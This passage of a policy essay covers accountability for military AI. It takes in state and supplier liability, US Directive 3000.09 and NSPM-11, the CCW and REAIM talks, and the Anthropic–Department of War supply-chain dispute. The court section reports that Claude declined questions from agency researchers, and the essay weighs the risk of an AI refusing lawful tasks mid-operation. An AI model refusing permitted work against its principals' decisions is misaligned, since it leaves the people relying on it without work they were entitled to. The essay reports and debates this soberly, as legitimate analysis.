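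**State responsibility.** A state must answer for violations by its armed forces whether or not any individual is guilty, and whether an AI agent fired the weapon or only recommended firing it. In 1996, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians killed when the USS Vincennes shot down their airliner, but it admitted no legal liability, and the Navy punished nobody. Such payments satisfy people who mainly want victims compensated, but not the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who wants somebody to bear the blame. Compensation also depends on the state's willingness to pay, because victims can rarely take a foreign government to court.

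People can also be blamed for earlier negligence, such as approving a system without proper tests. Sparrow allows for negligent designers, so his argument depends on a machine that everybody tested with care. His critics can reply that if testers know how often the agent picks a wrong target, the people who field it accept those errors, as a gunner accepts that shells scatter. If testers don't know, fielding it for lethal work is reckless. I think this is the best of the three replies, and it also explains why the weak state of testing is a legal problem and not just a technical one.

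It handles shared fault poorly, however, and an agent that only makes recommendations worsens the problem. At Minab, an analyst logged a change in the wrong system, officials cut the civilian-harm teams, and staff expected a warning that never came. Each failure might be too small to justify punishing anyone. The person who signed the approval is then the easiest to blame, even if they had the least chance of spotting the error. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs a crash.

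Suppliers are harder to hold liable. In 1992, a US appeals court dismissed a suit by relatives of the airliner's passengers against the United States and the companies that built the Vincennes' combat system. It held that the law bars such claims over combat, including those against the makers. A 1988 Supreme Court decision also protects a military supplier whose product meets the government's specifications, but only if the supplier warned of dangers that it knew about and the government didn't. A company that believes its model is too unreliable for some use therefore has a legal as well as a moral reason to say so.

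### What the official rules cover

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, last reissued in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", as quoted in AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). It does not require a human to approve every shot. Senior officials must approve certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, but some systems are exempt, such as supervised defences against incoming missiles.

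The directive governs weapons and explicitly excludes cyber capabilities and unarmed platforms. An agent that ranks targets for an officer doesn't need the senior approval, because the officer formally selects the target. An agent like the one planned under ECHOTRIBBLE is exempt because it is a cyber tool, even if it chooses what to disable without asking anyone.

President Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, gave the Pentagon 90 days to revise the directive and requires a review every year, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI*. The deadline passed on 3 September, and there is no public sign of a new version. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the definitions rather than replacing them, and warns that people still disagree about what an autonomous weapon is.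 If the revised directive still covers only weapons, it won't apply to most of the agents now in headquarters.

The US military's revision of its targeting doctrine, made in April without an announcement, may matter sooner. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV, says the new text foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas today a person initiates them. The doctrine also says that the speed of future war may require fully autonomous systems. It says that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas, and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but doesn't supply them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That can be true alongside the doctrine's new chapter, which is about the future, because the official was describing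 the present.

International talks have also concentrated on weapons. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as booby traps and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so one objection can block a measure. The 2021 review conference sent the subject back to experts, as Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* reported.

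The next review conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, achieved slightly more. A group of government experts now has two years to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). About 100 countries had wanted binding rules soon. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other countries had proposed formal treaty negotiations, but the proposal did not win consensus.

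Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a significant achievement and said that a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) called it a missed opportunity. It wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people directly, with limits on the rest. It also pointed out that 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had backed negotiations a month earlier.

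Russian procedural objections forced some formal sessions to be cancelled, and InfoCom reports that some observers and former officers want governments to prepare for talks outside the convention. Governments negotiated the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines that way. But the United States, Russia and China never joined that ban, and a treaty on autonomous weapons without them would not cover much of the technology it was meant to regulate.

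The REAIM process (Responsible AI in the Military Domain), which began with a summit in The Hague in 2023, covers military AI of every kind, including decision support, but its declarations are not binding. At the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, 35 of 85 countries signed, not including the United States or China. Governments have called for human judgment in both the CCW and REAIM talks, but Davidovic thinks some agents make that judgment ineffective. If she is right, governments are buying products that conflict with a principle they have endorsed.

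Put side by side, the rules leave several uses uncovered by anything except voluntary principles and the general law of war:

| Use | Directive 3000.09 | CCW talks | REAIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon that selects and engages targets | Covered, with senior approval for some | The main subject | Covered, not binding |
| Agent that ranks targets for an officer | No senior approval needed | Largely outside | Covered, not binding |
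| Agent that tasks unarmed sensors | Outside | Outside | Covered, not binding |
| Cyber agent that picks its own targets | Exempt | Probably outside | Covered, not binding |

The second row describes the most common wartime use so far, and the last describes one of the most independent agents any armed force has publicly asked for.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War

Suppliers can set limits through their contracts. Anthropic refused to let the Department of War use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, but Hegseth insisted that suppliers accept all lawful uses. In February 2026, the dispute became public, and Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude. On 3 March, Hegseth formally excluded Anthropic from the Department's supply chain under two laws, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s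 Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

Anthropic's limit on weapons was narrower than it appears from the dispute. Like the Pentagon's own directive, it applies to autonomous weapons and does not cover most decision support, so it would not have prevented Claude's reported ranking of targets in the war on Iran.

Other companies accepted the Department's terms in some form. xAI agreed to let its models be used for all lawful purposes in classified systems. OpenAI announced an agreement in late February that also permits lawful uses but lists prohibitions of its own. Its published wording bars OpenAI's models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Department policy requires human control. Because Directive 3000.09 doesn't require human approval of each shot, this prohibition may rule out little. In response to such concerns, OpenAI said that its models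 run only in data centres, not aboard weapons, and that it keeps its own safeguards. It also said that the contract refers to the rules as they stood at signing, so a later revision can't loosen the contract's limits. In May, the Department announced agreements for its classified networks with companies including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia.

NSPM-11 then turned the Department's position into general policy. Mondaq reports that contracts must ensure that no company can block, disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system that national security agencies rely on. As far as the law permits, agencies must also end contracts with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" at odds with the policy. OpenAI says it keeps control of its own safeguards, but it is hard to see how a supplier could do so without some power to block a use.

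The courts have split because the two laws differ. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled against the government under a law she read as covering adversaries who might sabotage a system. She found that officials had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the exclusion by two votes to one under the other law, which covers anyone able to disrupt or manipulate a system.

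ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions but held that the issue was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The court cited two incidents: researchers at one agency had put questions to Claude that it declined to answer, and Anthropic had objected that a possible military operation would break its terms. The court thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear a refusal in the middle of an operation, with lives at stake. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply-chain risk.

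Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that he did not give it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. Foretek (2026) reports in *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* that its supporters include former CIA director Leon Panetta and a group of Catholic theologians. The government opposed the request on 18 November, and the court had not decided by 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the court to agree to a rehearing because it had overturned three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018. In the meantime, the Department can keep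 removing Claude and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the Department. The ruling does not bind other federal agencies.

### Who should decide

The case for letting the government set the limits starts with accountability. Voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but neither can dismiss a company's chief executive for setting the wrong limits. An army that buys from five suppliers could also face five sets of rules, and an officer might learn which one applied only when a model refused an order. Laws already forbid soldiers to attack civilians. On this view, if those laws are too weak for AI agents, governments should strengthen them rather than let suppliers veto military uses.

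This argument is plainly right that a refusal an officer doesn't expect can kill people, whether a company's ethics or a software fault caused it. Its claim that elected representatives are making these decisions is weaker, because Congress did not write Directive 3000.09 and the public can't read the new targeting doctrine. "All lawful uses" also means less than it appears to, because so few specific rules apply to agents.

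Suppliers' knowledge of their own products is part of the case for letting them set limits. Anthropic argued that current models aren't reliable enough to select and engage targets without people, according to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), an opinion piece otherwise sympathetic to the Pentagon. A crane manufacturer may similarly refuse to approve a fifteen-tonne lift on a crane rated for ten, even if the lift is legal. Some officers share the concern about reliability. AP reports that Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, told a conference that he can see AI determining targets in future, but that people must be confident it will deliver violence only where they intend.

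But the crane comparison applies to only one of Anthropic's two limits. Its objection to mass surveillance is about Americans' privacy, and would be stronger if the model worked perfectly. That is a political judgment, which the company is entitled to make about its own product but can't defend as engineering. Even on reliability, a customer that tests the model in its own conditions may come to know more than the maker.

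A supplier's right to refuse doesn't entitle it to the contract. Even people who side with Anthropic can accept that the Department may buy from another supplier. It is harder to settle whether the Department may also stop its other contractors from using Claude on the Department's work. Both sides call the model unreliable, the Department because it fears Claude will refuse a lawful task, and Anthropic because it fears Claude will carry one out badly. An independent laboratory could measure both risks by giving Claude several hundred lawful targeting tasks with known answers and counting refusals and wrong targets separately.
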